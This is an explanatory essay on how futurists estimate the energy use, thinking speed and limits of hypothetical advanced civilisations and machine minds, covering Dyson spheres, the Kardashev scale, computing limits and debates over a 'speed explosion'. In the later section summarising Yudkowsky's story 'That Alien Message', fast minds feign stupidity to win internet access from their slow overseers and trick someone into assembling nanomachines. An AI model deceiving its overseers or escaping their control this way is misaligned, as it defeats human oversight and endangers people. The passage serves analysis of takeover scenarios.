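# How futurists reason about the speed, size and minds of hypothetical advanced civilisations

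## The hypothetical civilisations and the method of physical limits

Since the 1960s, physicists, astronomers, futurists and transhumanists (people who hope to extend human abilities through technology) have tried to work out what a civilisation far more advanced than ours could do. They ask how much energy it could use, how fast its minds could think, how large a single mind could become and how long thinking could go on. The civilisation may be alien or descended from humans. Nobody has observed one, so writers start from physical limits on energy, heat, computing and the speed of signals. Most then add assumptions about growth, competition and motive, which rest on weaker evidence. Many scenarios are postbiological, meaning the minds run on machines instead of living tissue.

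### From space globes to star-sized computers

Much of the subject goes back to *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), by the crystallographer J. D. Bernal. Bernal imagined colonists living in hollow globes about ten miles across, which they would build from asteroids and run on sunlight. He reasoned that this would waste less of the Sun's energy, since the Earth catches only about one two-billionth of it. He expected the colonists to build more globes, compete for light, spread to other stars and eventually turn stars into efficient heat engines.

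Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) tells the history of humanity over the next two billion years. Stapledon called the book myth and thought prophecy futile except in the simplest matters, but he wanted imagination to stay within what his own culture could regard as possible. He warned that readers can calculate such spans of time without being able to picture them, so he included five time charts. The first covers 2,000 years on either side of the present, and each of the next three covers a hundred times as much as the one before. The fifth runs from ten trillion years ago to five trillion years ahead.

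Powers of ten do the same job in notation. The raised number is the number of zeros, so 10³ is a thousand and 10¹² a trillion. A negative raised number gives a fraction, so 10⁻⁹ is a billionth. Stapledon's first four charts reach 2 × 10³, 2 × 10⁵, 2 × 10⁷ and 2 × 10⁹ years into the future. To multiply two powers of ten, one adds the raised numbers. Each increase of one in the raised number is an "order of magnitude", and many estimates in this field are meant to be right only to the nearest order of magnitude. Numbers that look similar in this notation can be very different in size. For example, 10³⁷ is a hundred billion times 10²⁶.

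Stapledon's *Star Maker* (1937) widened the view to the whole cosmos. Its preface credits Bernal's book for the novel's artificial planets. The essay *Olaf Stapledon* points out that the book compresses the action of the earlier novel into less than a paragraph. The encyclopaedia article *Dyson sphere* quotes the novel's image of solar systems wrapped in a "gauze of light-traps" as the first modern description of such a structure.

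In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson turned that image into a calculation, asking whether a species could use the mass of Jupiter and the whole output of the Sun. Taking Jupiter apart would need about 10³⁷ joules, as much as the Sun radiates in 800 years. Spread around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, the material would form a layer two to three metres thick, enough for living space and machinery. Some readers thought he meant a solid shell. The astronomer Jason Wright (2020), in a history of the idea, reports that Dyson replied the same year that a solid shell was mechanically impossible and that he had meant a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits. A Dyson sphere is a swarm of orbiting structures that captures most of a star's light. The name apparently comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who used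 it in 1964.

In his paper on interstellar radio messages, Kardashev sorted the possible senders by the power available to them. A Type I civilisation used about 4 × 10¹² watts, which was humanity's consumption at the time. Type II could harness the output of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III had power on the scale of its galaxy's output, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts. Valentin Ivanov, an astronomer who has built on the scheme, told Space.com for *The Kardashev scale* that Kardashev picked things that are easy to visualise. According to Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014), Kardashev's wording leaves it unclear whether a Type II civilisation must collect its own star's light or need only use a comparable amount of power from anywhere. Ćirković (2016) makes a smaller complaint, that Roman numerals have no zero and so leave no place for a society before technology.

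The astronomer Carl Sagan proposed a decimal version of the Kardashev scale in 1973, with Type 1 at 10¹⁶ watts and each further type 10¹⁰ times higher. A civilisation that uses P watts has the rating K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10. Sagan's Type 1 is closer than Kardashev's to a true planetary level, since about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight strike the Earth.

| Power user | Power (watts) | Decimal type |
|---|---|---|
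| Kardashev's Type I (humanity in 1964) | 4 × 10¹² | 0.66 |
| Humanity in 2015 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 0.72 |
| Kardashev's Type II | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 |
| Kardashev's Type III | 4 × 10³⁷ | 3.16 |

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Later writers usually speak of superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work. Another kind of machine mind is the emulation, a hypothetical computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. An emulation need not be cleverer than the person it copies, but an operator could run it faster or slower, or run several copies at once.

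Transhumanists brought these two lines of thought, large energies and machine minds, together on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum where they argued about the far future in the 1990s. They discussed "Jupiter brains", hypothetical planet-sized computers. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, tentatively credits the term to Perry Metzger and reviews what physics would allow such a machine to do. The economist Robin Hanson (1999) announced that review to the list in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism*. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg told a puzzled reader that a Jupiter brain might not be close to Jupiter's size or resemble a brain. It is a gigantic computer, and most people who discuss it imagine it running one vast intellect or a whole society of software minds.

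A rival design soon followed. Robert Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, told the list that Jupiter brains were obsolete, because a body of that size could not use a star's full power without melting. His alternative was the Matrioshka brain, a star-powered computer of nested Dyson spheres, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. The name refers to Russian nesting dolls, and Bradbury chose it quite openly because an idea needs a cool name to become popular. He put its capacity for thought at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ times that of all humanity. (Whether the nesting gains anything is now in dispute.)

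Sandberg brought this work into academia at the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 and which closed in 2024. Astronomers looked for the structures. Wright's history describes a search of 384 nearby Sun-like stars that found no good candidates. Another search, using spectra from the infrared satellite IRAS, found four good candidates, all of them probably distant red giants.

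### Limits, existence proofs and forecasts

Bernal, Dyson, Sandberg and the astronomers all assume that well-established physics holds everywhere and for everyone, then work out what it makes impossible, some more carefully than others. Sandberg opens by claiming that these physical limits constrain intelligent beings whatever their motives, culture or technology.

The heat of a Dyson sphere is a simple case. Energy cannot pile up inside the sphere indefinitely, so in the long run the sphere must radiate as much power as it absorbs. Sandberg's *Dyson Sphere FAQ* gives the resulting temperature as

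T = (E / 4πr²ησ)^(1/4)

where E is the star's power, r the radius of the sphere, η its emissivity (how well it radiates, with 1 as the maximum) and σ a constant of nature. For the Sun's output, a radius of twice the Earth's distance and an emissivity of 1, T comes to about 278 kelvin, or 5 °C. A body at that temperature glows most strongly at a wavelength of about ten microns, in the infrared, which is where Dyson told astronomers to look. Nothing in the calculation depends on what the inhabitants do with the energy, provided that they do not beam it away or store it.

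Ruling out what physics forbids sets an upper limit on what a civilisation could do. To show that something is possible within that limit, Dyson used a second kind of argument, which he called an existence proof. He set it out in 1966, and Wright (2023) quotes it in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*. Dyson described "crude and clumsy methods which would be adequate for doing various things", such as dismantling planets, and reasoned that his conclusion would still stand if a better method turned up. Even a bad design proves that something is possible if it breaks no physical law. It doesn't establish what the thing would cost, when it might be built or how likely it is. Nor does it establish that the design is reliable, since a design can satisfy every equation its author checked and fail one he left out.

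The two arguments together put bounds on a civilisation's abilities, but neither is a forecast. The Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and no civilisation living on sunlight can use more power than that for long. One that burned Jupiter's hydrogen in fusion reactors might, so the ceiling depends on which resources one counts. How soon humanity might reach a given ceiling depends on how fast its power use grows. Kardashev's Type II civilisation uses 10¹⁴ times as much power as his Type I. Growth of 1 per cent a year would close that gap in about 3,200 years, the figure Kardashev himself gave, and growth of 2 per cent in about 1,600. With no growth, the gap would never close. Present practice doesn't indicate the timing, since Wright estimates that all the solar panels humanity has put into Earth orbit block roughly 10⁻¹⁹ of the Sun's light.

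Writers do slide from claims about what is possible to claims about what will happen, sometimes within a page. Dyson says in his 1960 paper that he is not arguing that any of this will happen in our solar system, only that it may have happened in others. Two paragraphs later he expects any intelligent species to surround its star within a few thousand years of industrialising. This expectation depends on the Malthusian premise that populations grow until they run out of resources, a claim about behaviour that doesn't follow from the laws of physics. Sandberg makes a similar move when he argues that competition for resources will push information processing up to its physical limits. Bernal was more open about making a forecast, and in his closing chapter he gave his scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance" of occurring.

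By 1966 Dyson had adopted a weaker premise that is more useful to astronomers. He declined to discuss motives and supposed only that one technological society in a million might feel driven to undertake any given enormous project that was physically possible. That may be enough for a search across many stars, because the search needs to find only one such society. The premise gives almost no guidance about any particular civilisation, such as our own.

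The assumption about physics carries some risk too. Bernal speculated that "magnetofugal waves", a contemporary proposal that never became accepted physics, might already have solved space travel. Dyson (1979) was stricter in *Time Without End* and stated his two premises, that the laws of physics do not change and that the relevant ones are already known. He supported the first with isotopes from a natural nuclear reactor that ran in Gabon two billion years ago, which show that nuclear and electrical forces cannot have drifted by more than a few parts in 10¹⁸ a year. He admitted that no experiment could support the second. For simplicity, he assumed the proton was perfectly stable, then had to add a note in proof that many new theories made it unstable, in which case all matter eventually dissolves. Limits that involve heat and signals over ordinary times are far safer than those about the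 remote future.

### Mind as structure

A physical limit on computing is a limit on minds only if a computer can have a mind. Dyson asked whether a person's consciousness depends on the particular substances in the head or only on how they are arranged. As an example, he asked whether a copy of his brain, with the same structure but made of different materials, would think it was him.

Dyson did not claim to know whether the "structure" hypothesis was true. He called himself a philosophical optimist and adopted it as a working hypothesis because it allows a quantitative discussion of life's future. That makes the hypothesis worth exploring but is not evidence for it. He also thought that experimental biology might settle the matter fairly soon, but it has not done so in nearly half a century.

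If the answer is "matter", Dyson held, life can never leave flesh and blood. It would need warmth, liquid water and a steady supply of free energy, and since a galaxy's supply is finite, life would eventually end. Conscious emulations and conscious Jupiter brains would be impossible, and life could not adapt to a cooling universe by slowing down, as Dyson had proposed. Dyson spheres could still house biological people, and their waste heat would still glow in the infrared. The limits on computing would still apply to machines that solve problems without any inner life, and such machines could still be dangerous or useful. The claims that would fail are those about who would be there to experience anything, which matter most to arguments that count future minds as morally important.

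The word "structure" also does not specify how much detail a copy must preserve. Dyson's formal hypothesis concerns a creature copied quantum state by quantum state. An emulation would keep only the detail needed to reproduce the brain's behaviour, so a reader could accept Dyson's version and still doubt that an emulation feels anything.

### Subjective time and speed-up

If minds can run on different hardware, they can run at different rates. Subjective time is time counted by a mind's own steps of thought instead of by an outside clock. A mind's speed-up is the amount of subjective time it passes through in a given period of outside time, divided by the amount a human passes through in the same period. A human therefore has a speed-up of 1. At a speed-up of 1,000, a mind does a year of thinking in just under nine hours, and at a million it does so in about 32 seconds. Speed-up can also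 be less than 1. At one thousandth, a year of thinking takes a thousand years.

Dyson gave the idea a mathematical form in 1979, with a creature's subjective time running in proportion to its temperature. Fifty years earlier, in his chapter on mechanised and linked minds, Bernal had suggested something similar, that what such a being grasps as its present might span years or even centuries. But a longer present doesn't imply faster thought, since a mind could grasp a whole century at once while thinking at an ordinary pace.

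An emulation's speed is fairly easy to compare with a person's, because the same model passes through the same steps whether the computer runs it quickly or slowly. The comparison is less exact for an alien or a newly designed mind, whose steps may have no human counterpart. Speed-up also measures only pace, and a mind a thousand times faster than a person may reason no better. A single figure can't describe a whole civilisation either, because individuals and the larger system may run at different speeds. In his post on Jupiter brains, Sandberg pictures individuals so fast that the outside world seems frozen to them, while the larger system they belong to coordinates slowly over long distances and deals with the universe at a convenient speed.

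## Estimating how much faster than a brain a machine mind could run

The simplest way to estimate the speed-up is to compare the parts of a brain with those of a computer. A busy neuron sends about 100 to 200 signals a second, while a circuit with a gigahertz clock takes a billion or more steps a second, a ratio of roughly ten million. A mind sped up by that much would live through a subjective year in about three seconds.

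The ten-million-fold ratio may overstate the speed-up in thought, because one thought may need very many circuit steps. A neuron combines inputs from thousands of others before it fires, and a processor needs many instructions to reproduce that. Suppose an emulation updates its model neurons 10,000 times in each subjective second, and each update takes 100 consecutive clock steps. A subjective second then takes a million consecutive steps, which a gigahertz machine completes in a thousandth of a second, for a speed-up of 1,000. If each update took 100,000 steps, the emulation would run no faster than a brain.

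The work per neuron can easily be that large. In the 1996 mailing-list reply *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Eugene Leitl estimated that a workstation of the time was equivalent to about 100 neurons running at biological speed. Workstations then ran at roughly 200 million clock cycles a second, so by Leitl's estimate each model neuron used about two million cycles a second.

More processors help only when the work divides into independent pieces. Sandberg gives the example of adding a million numbers in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018). One processor needs about a million steps. A million processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting totals in pairs, and so on, finishing in about 20 rounds. Other problems can't be divided this way. To follow three bodies that pull on one another, a computer must calculate each position from the one before. The longest chain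 of steps that each depend on the previous one sets a minimum time, however many processors there are.

The brain seems to work through short chains of sequential steps. People can recognise a face in about half a second, which leaves time for at most a hundred or so neural signals in a row, so most of the work must happen in parallel. This makes it easier to run an emulation quickly, because adding processors is easier than making one processor faster.

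### Counting the brain's operations

Another method is to estimate how many elementary operations a second a machine would need to do a brain's work, then divide the machine's total capacity by that number. That number is hard to estimate. A brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse handles one signal a second on average, and each signal takes one operation, the total is 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 100 signals a second and 100 operations per signal, the total is 10¹⁸.

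Published estimates differ by far more than that. The roboticist Hans Moravec arrived at about 10¹⁴ in 1998 by comparing the retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, then scaling up to the whole brain. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concluded in 2020 that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ would probably be enough. Both estimated the computing power needed to match the brain's performance with suitable software. In their 2008 study of brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom instead estimated the power needed to copy a brain, which depends on how much detail the copy must keep. The table applies some of these figures to a machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, about the level of the largest scientific supercomputers.

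| What the machine must reproduce | Operations per subjective second | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's performance (Moravec) | 10¹⁴ | 10,000 |
| A network of simple firing neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| The electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10²² | 1/10,000 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 10⁻²⁵ |

Few people think an emulation would need to track every molecule, but even the first three rows differ by a factor of a hundred million. A speed-up below 1 is also conceivable. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge allowed that a human-equivalent mind might run on hardware weaker than a brain if its makers accepted a slower speed, though he thought this far-fetched.

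Dividing the totals also doesn't show whether the machine would run one fast mind or several slower ones. On Moravec's figure, the supercomputer could produce 10,000 subjective seconds of thought every second. If the chain of consecutive steps limits any one mind to a speed-up of 1,000, as in the example above, the machine can only use its full capacity by running ten minds at once. Adding more hardware would then allow it to run more minds, but wouldn't make any of them faster.

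### The quantum limit on state changes

To judge how good hardware could become, which brain estimates can't show, physicists use a limit that depends only on energy. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin asked how soon an isolated system can reach a state orthogonal to its starting state, meaning one that a measurement could distinguish perfectly from it. A computer must make this kind of change to switch a bit from 0 to 1.

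Their proof is short. A quantum state is a mixture of energy levels Eₙ with weights pₙ, and each level oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time t begins at 1 and must fall to 0. Its real part is the sum of pₙ cos(2πEₙt/h), where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For any x of zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Putting this into the sum makes the real part at least 1 − 4Et/h, plus a term proportional to the imaginary part, where E is the average energy above the system's lowest level. When the states are orthogonal both parts are zero, so

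t ≥ h / 4E.

Earlier results had used the spread of energies instead of the average, so they did not rule out arbitrarily fast change in a system with little energy but a wide spread. Margolus and Levitin ruled this out. They also found that a system can sustain the rate 4E/h only while it alternates between two states. When it passes through a long sequence of different states, the maximum is 2E/h, or about 3 × 10³³ changes a second for each joule.

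The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), applied the result to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop". He counted all its mass as usable energy, which is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc², so the limit of 4E/h is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. For long sequences of states, the limit is half that, or 2.7 × 10⁵⁰. Splitting the energy among more logic gates doesn't change the total, because each gate then runs more slowly.

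Lloyd gave several reasons why nobody should expect to build this machine. To free all its energy, the laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation at about 6 × 10⁸ kelvin, and Lloyd compared its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to correct its errors and send the unwanted information out through its surface as heat. The surface could release this heat fast enough only if fewer than one operation in 10¹⁰ went wrong. Even then, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts would flow through the device, which is the output of the Sun. Lloyd's estimate for a kilogram of ordinary matter is much lower, at 10⁴⁰ operations per second. He assumed one bit on each of 10²⁵ atomic nuclei and 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second.

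Most of the computing power of Lloyd's laptop would go into running more minds rather than faster ones. At 10¹⁸ operations per subjective second, it could run about 5 × 10³² brains at normal speed. But when the laptop uses all its memory, each bit changes only about 10¹⁹ times a second. If an emulation needs a million consecutive steps per subjective second, it could run at most about 10¹³ times faster than a brain.

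The limit is also weaker than it first appeared. Margolus and Levitin bounded the time a whole system takes to become fully distinguishable from its earlier state, and many later writers treated this as the shortest time for one step of a computation. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Stephen Jordan (2017) described counterexamples to this interpretation, quantum systems whose clock speed grows without limit relative to their energy as the computation gets longer. A firm limit on computing speed therefore needs further assumptions about how densely information can be packed and how fast it can travel. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) also reports this correction.

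Many systems cannot quite reach the bound. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies those that can. A system cannot if every one of its possible states has some probability, which thermal noise ensures in a warm body. According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), quantum computers reach the bound if one counts only the energy that operates their logic gates. Most information processing in living things is far slower than the bound allows, though some steps of photosynthesis can match it.

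### From molecules to the Planck time

In 1999, Sandberg took a more practical approach and asked how fast particular kinds of matter can switch. In molecules, chemical bonds set the limit. A part that switches 10¹⁵ times a second needs energy of roughly h × 10¹⁵, or 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A bond in diamond breaks at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so a much faster molecular computer would break its own bonds.

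Nuclear reactions happen in about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. A computer that switched at this pace would need stable structures in matter as dense as a neutron star, and nobody knows whether such structures can exist. The shortest timescale considered here is the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, below which physicists don't know what time means. The table below is based on a neuron that sends 100 signals a second and, as before, a million consecutive steps per subjective second.

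| Switching process | Seconds per step | Ratio to a neuron | Speed-up of one emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigahertz clock | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁷ | 10³ |
| Molecular | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10¹³ | 10⁹ |
| Nuclear | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Planck time | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2 × 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10³⁷ |

Sandberg miscalculates the switching energies in his paper. He gives 3.75 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for a nuclear switch and 3 joules for one at the Planck time. His own formula, Planck's constant divided by 2π and by the switching time, gives about 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ joules and 2 × 10⁹ joules, both hundreds of millions of times higher. A single switch at the Planck time would take about as much energy as a full tank of petrol contains. The mistake doesn't affect the switching times, but it makes the fastest switches even less practical than the paper suggests.

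Million-fold speed-ups, at which a subjective year takes 31.5 seconds, are common in this literature and are well within the molecular limit. On the table's assumption, a machine running this fast would need to take a step every 10⁻¹² seconds. Sandberg noted in 2018 that single semiconductor and optical devices could already switch about that fast, but complete computers were about five orders of magnitude slower than the molecular limit allows.

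### The runaway-speed argument

None of these ceilings shows when machines would reach it. Some writers have argued that machines would approach them very quickly once machines did the research, because each faster computer could design the next one in less time. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a "speed explosion". He distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one, and either could happen without the other.

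Chalmers traces the idea to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Solomonoff's equations, however, describe researchers who become cheaper and more numerous, not ones who think faster. Let c be the size of the computer-science community, human and machine together, with the human community as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

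dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

In Solomonoff's model, spending adds researchers, and researchers make computing cheaper. He set the constant A at 0.1733 so that a research community of fixed size 1 would double x, the computing power a dollar buys, every four years. As the community grows, x doubles sooner and further researchers become cheaper, so the community's size, c, reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive rate of spending, R. At R = 0.1, this takes about 11 years.

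He estimated that ten thousand machines, each with a brain's computing power, would have cost about $100 billion in 1985, and he expected the price to fall a thousandfold in 40 years, to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 would put the "infinity point" around 2036. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold, because in science an infinite result usually means that the equations have stopped being valid.

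Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on AI risk, supplied the version about speed. Leitl's message of November 1996 quotes him as saying that computer power doubles every two subjective years, so that it goes to infinity four years after machine researchers reach human equivalence. Later the same day Yudkowsky (1996), in a message headed *Sites*, announced a web page that made the case at length. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so their next two subjective years take one year of outside time, and the steps add up as

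2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but he thinks the argument gives some reason to expect speeds near the physical limit. The arithmetic supports him if the premises hold. Twenty doublings would multiply speed by about a million, roughly the gap between a gigahertz clock and the molecular limit, and the twentieth would finish two minutes before the end of the fourth year, when the argument predicts infinite speed.

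### Testing the premises

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the growth assumptions behind such scenarios lack support. He had called them "implausible" in a working-paper version (Thorstad 2022) but softened this to "undersupported" for publication. He grants that explosive growth is physically possible and puts the burden of proof on those who expect it. As a warning, he cites a 1960 model of world population that fitted past data well but reached infinity in 2026, when the actual population is a little over eight billion.

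Thorstad argues against explosive growth in intelligence, so some of his objections apply better than others to an argument about speed. One premise of that argument is that computing speed keeps doubling. Leitl objected at the time that computers were already near saturation and were hardly getting faster at fetching data from memory. Clock speeds then rose more than tenfold before levelling off at a few gigahertz in the mid-2000s. Since then, most gains have come from running more operations in parallel and at lower cost. When Sandberg fitted the price of computing with curves that eventually flatten, the median still left room for about 20 orders of magnitude of improvement. He also reports that gains from better algorithms are often 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware. Cheaper operations fit Solomonoff's growing population of researchers better than Yudkowsky's accelerating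 ones, unless designers can use the extra operations to reduce the number of steps that must run one after another.

The argument also works only if each doubling takes the same amount of thought. Thorstad replies that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. His main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more on research.

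This is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. If each doubling takes r times as much subjective work as the one before, the total time is 4/(2 − r) years, provided r is below 2. An eighteen-fold fall in productivity over 43 years implies an r of about 1.14, which raises the total from four years to about four years and eight months. At r = 2, the extra work cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and the doublings never speed up. Thorstad acknowledges that many defenders of explosive growth already include diminishing productivity in their models. But the historical figure comes from decades when transistors had plenty of room to shrink. The smallest are now only about ten times the width of an atom, and r could rise steeply as that room runs out.

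Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. Designing a chip takes thought, but people or machines must also mine materials, build factories and generate power, and Thorstad doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. If a tenth of each original two-year step is physical work that never speeds up, no doubling can take less than about ten weeks. Speed then no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, and twenty doublings take 7.6 years. If half of each step is physical work, they take 22 years, compared with 40 at the ordinary pace. A very fast machine mind therefore remains possible within a decade or so, but only if thinking takes up nearly all of the time needed to develop chips.

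Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's 1996 page is now labelled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorses its reasoning from hardware trends. In a later post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked how much progress would slow if Intel's engineers had to work on computers from 1998. He wrote that anyone who expected it to fall to the 1998 rate would be "way off base". The example concerns the engineers' tools, not the speed of their minds, but it counts against the idea that progress is simply proportional to computing power. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he recast the problem as one about the returns on reinvested thought, meaning how much further improvement each gain in ability produces.

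Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, gives the example of computer chess, where more than 30 years of exponential growth in computing produced only linear growth in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. Vinge had similarly suggested in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the hardware's. If so, a speed explosion could still happen, because the same mind would run faster, but the extra speed might add little intelligence.

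The chess evidence depends on the choice of scale, however. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64 per cent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8. A straight-line rise in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad's better example is the number of transistors in leading chips, which rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022. Hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent, and he asks those who expect intelligence to keep pace with hardware to explain what such a multiple would mean.

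## What a fast mind gains when the outside world stays slow

Speeding up a mind a million times would not make cells divide or concrete harden any faster. Writers disagree about how much the extra thinking time would help. Some expect such a mind to learn from a few observations what took humans centuries to discover, then act before anyone noticed. Others expect it to spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

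### Learning a lot from a little

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind does, but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes the two other forms he identifies. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't manage in practice.

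*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's simplest example, an emulation on fast hardware. Running 10,000 times faster than a brain, it reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom also imagines a mind with a speed-up of 10,000 watching a friend drop a teacup. The cup seems to fall for several hours, long enough to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap. This somewhat overstates the time, since a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would feel like an hour and a quarter at that speed. Waiting a day for the replacement to be delivered would feel like 27 years.

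The guide also compares speeding up one mind with adding more minds. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet about ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Extra speed should therefore be at least as useful as extra minds for most tasks, although a group may know a wider range of things.

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a fast civilisation could learn from very little data. The fast minds are humans in a world like ours, except that the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The slow minds are the aliens running that world as a simulation.

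The story begins when stars start to change brightness, one each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. The changes form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns when read as ones and zeros, with 32 bits in each cell. The grid takes about a month and a half to arrive and holds 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. After years of study, two explanations remain. In one, the grid is a picture projected from a five-dimensional space.

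A second grid arrives ten years after the first. It fits the five-dimensional explanation, with small movements, but not the rival one. The third grid shows how the movements change over time and forces people to substantially revise the physics they had guessed. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as expected. Thousands of years later, people realise that some of the objects in the pictures are aliens trying to teach them the word "rock".

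After a million years the aliens explain how to reply. The humans pretend to be stupid, persuade the aliens to give them internet access and spend about a century solving the aliens' equivalent of protein folding. They then trick someone into mixing proteins that arrive by post, which assemble themselves into tiny machines. Counted from the aliens' first attempt to communicate, all this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, so the humans' time runs about 6 × 10¹⁰ times faster. The grids that reach the humans once every ten years are therefore frames of an ordinary video, which plays at about 190 frames a second on the aliens' clock.

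Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his data. He writes that an ideal reasoner watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame. In theory, one bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so n bits can pick out one of 2ⁿ equally likely hypotheses. Twenty bits are enough for a million hypotheses. The first grid has over four million bits, though repeated information doesn't count twice.

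But thinking of a theory is easier than confirming it. The predictions of general relativity and Newton's theory for a falling apple differ by around one part in a billion, far less than a webcam can detect, so no amount of thought about the video could settle which is right. Yudkowsky claims only that the reasoner would consider general relativity, and allows that Newton's theory might remain the favourite. Besides speed, the humans he imagines have the advantages of being numerous and brilliant and already knowing a great deal of mathematics and physics.

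### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Yudkowsky's humans still have to wait for the outside world. By the story's figures, they spend about 45 minutes of the three days learning to reply, winning the aliens' trust and exploring their network. They presumably spend most of the rest waiting for laboratory work, post and construction, which all happen at alien speed.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly criticised a similar scenario in *Thinkism* (2008), whose title is his name for the belief that thinking alone can solve problems. In the version he quotes, a new superintelligence works out how to design proteins within hours, orders them from online laboratories and receives the ingredients for nanotechnology by courier two days later. Kelly expected little to happen the day after such a machine appeared.

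Kelly argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all of published science, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Researchers must get them from living things, which take days, months or years to show a result. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulation doesn't remove the problem, since someone must still test a simulated cell against a real one, at the real one's pace. Kelly accepts that a superintelligence would speed up science, and hopes it would do so significantly, but he denies that the results would be instant.

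Some of his examples are stronger than others. A study of whether a treatment helps people live past 100 has to wait for them to grow old. Protein folding is a weaker case. DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 can now predict the shapes of most proteins in minutes or hours, where laboratories used to need months or years for each one. But it could replace later experiments only because it had learned from more than 100,000 structures that experimenters had measured over half a century.

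### Amdahl's law

Yudkowsky and Kelly both allow for some thinking and some waiting, so much of their disagreement is about proportions. A rule from computing shows why the proportions matter. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that can use them. The same is true of a project in which only the thinking gets faster. If thinking takes up a fraction p of the original time and becomes s times faster, then

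overall gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Here 1 − p is the share of the original time that stays the same, and p/s is what the thinking share shrinks to. A ten-year project with nine years of thinking and one year of experiments has a p of 0.9. If the thinking runs a million times faster, the nine years shrink to less than five minutes. The experiments still take a year, so the project goes only ten times faster. During that year the mind lives through a million subjective years, of which the project needs only nine.

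| Share of thinking (p) | Gain if thinking is 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
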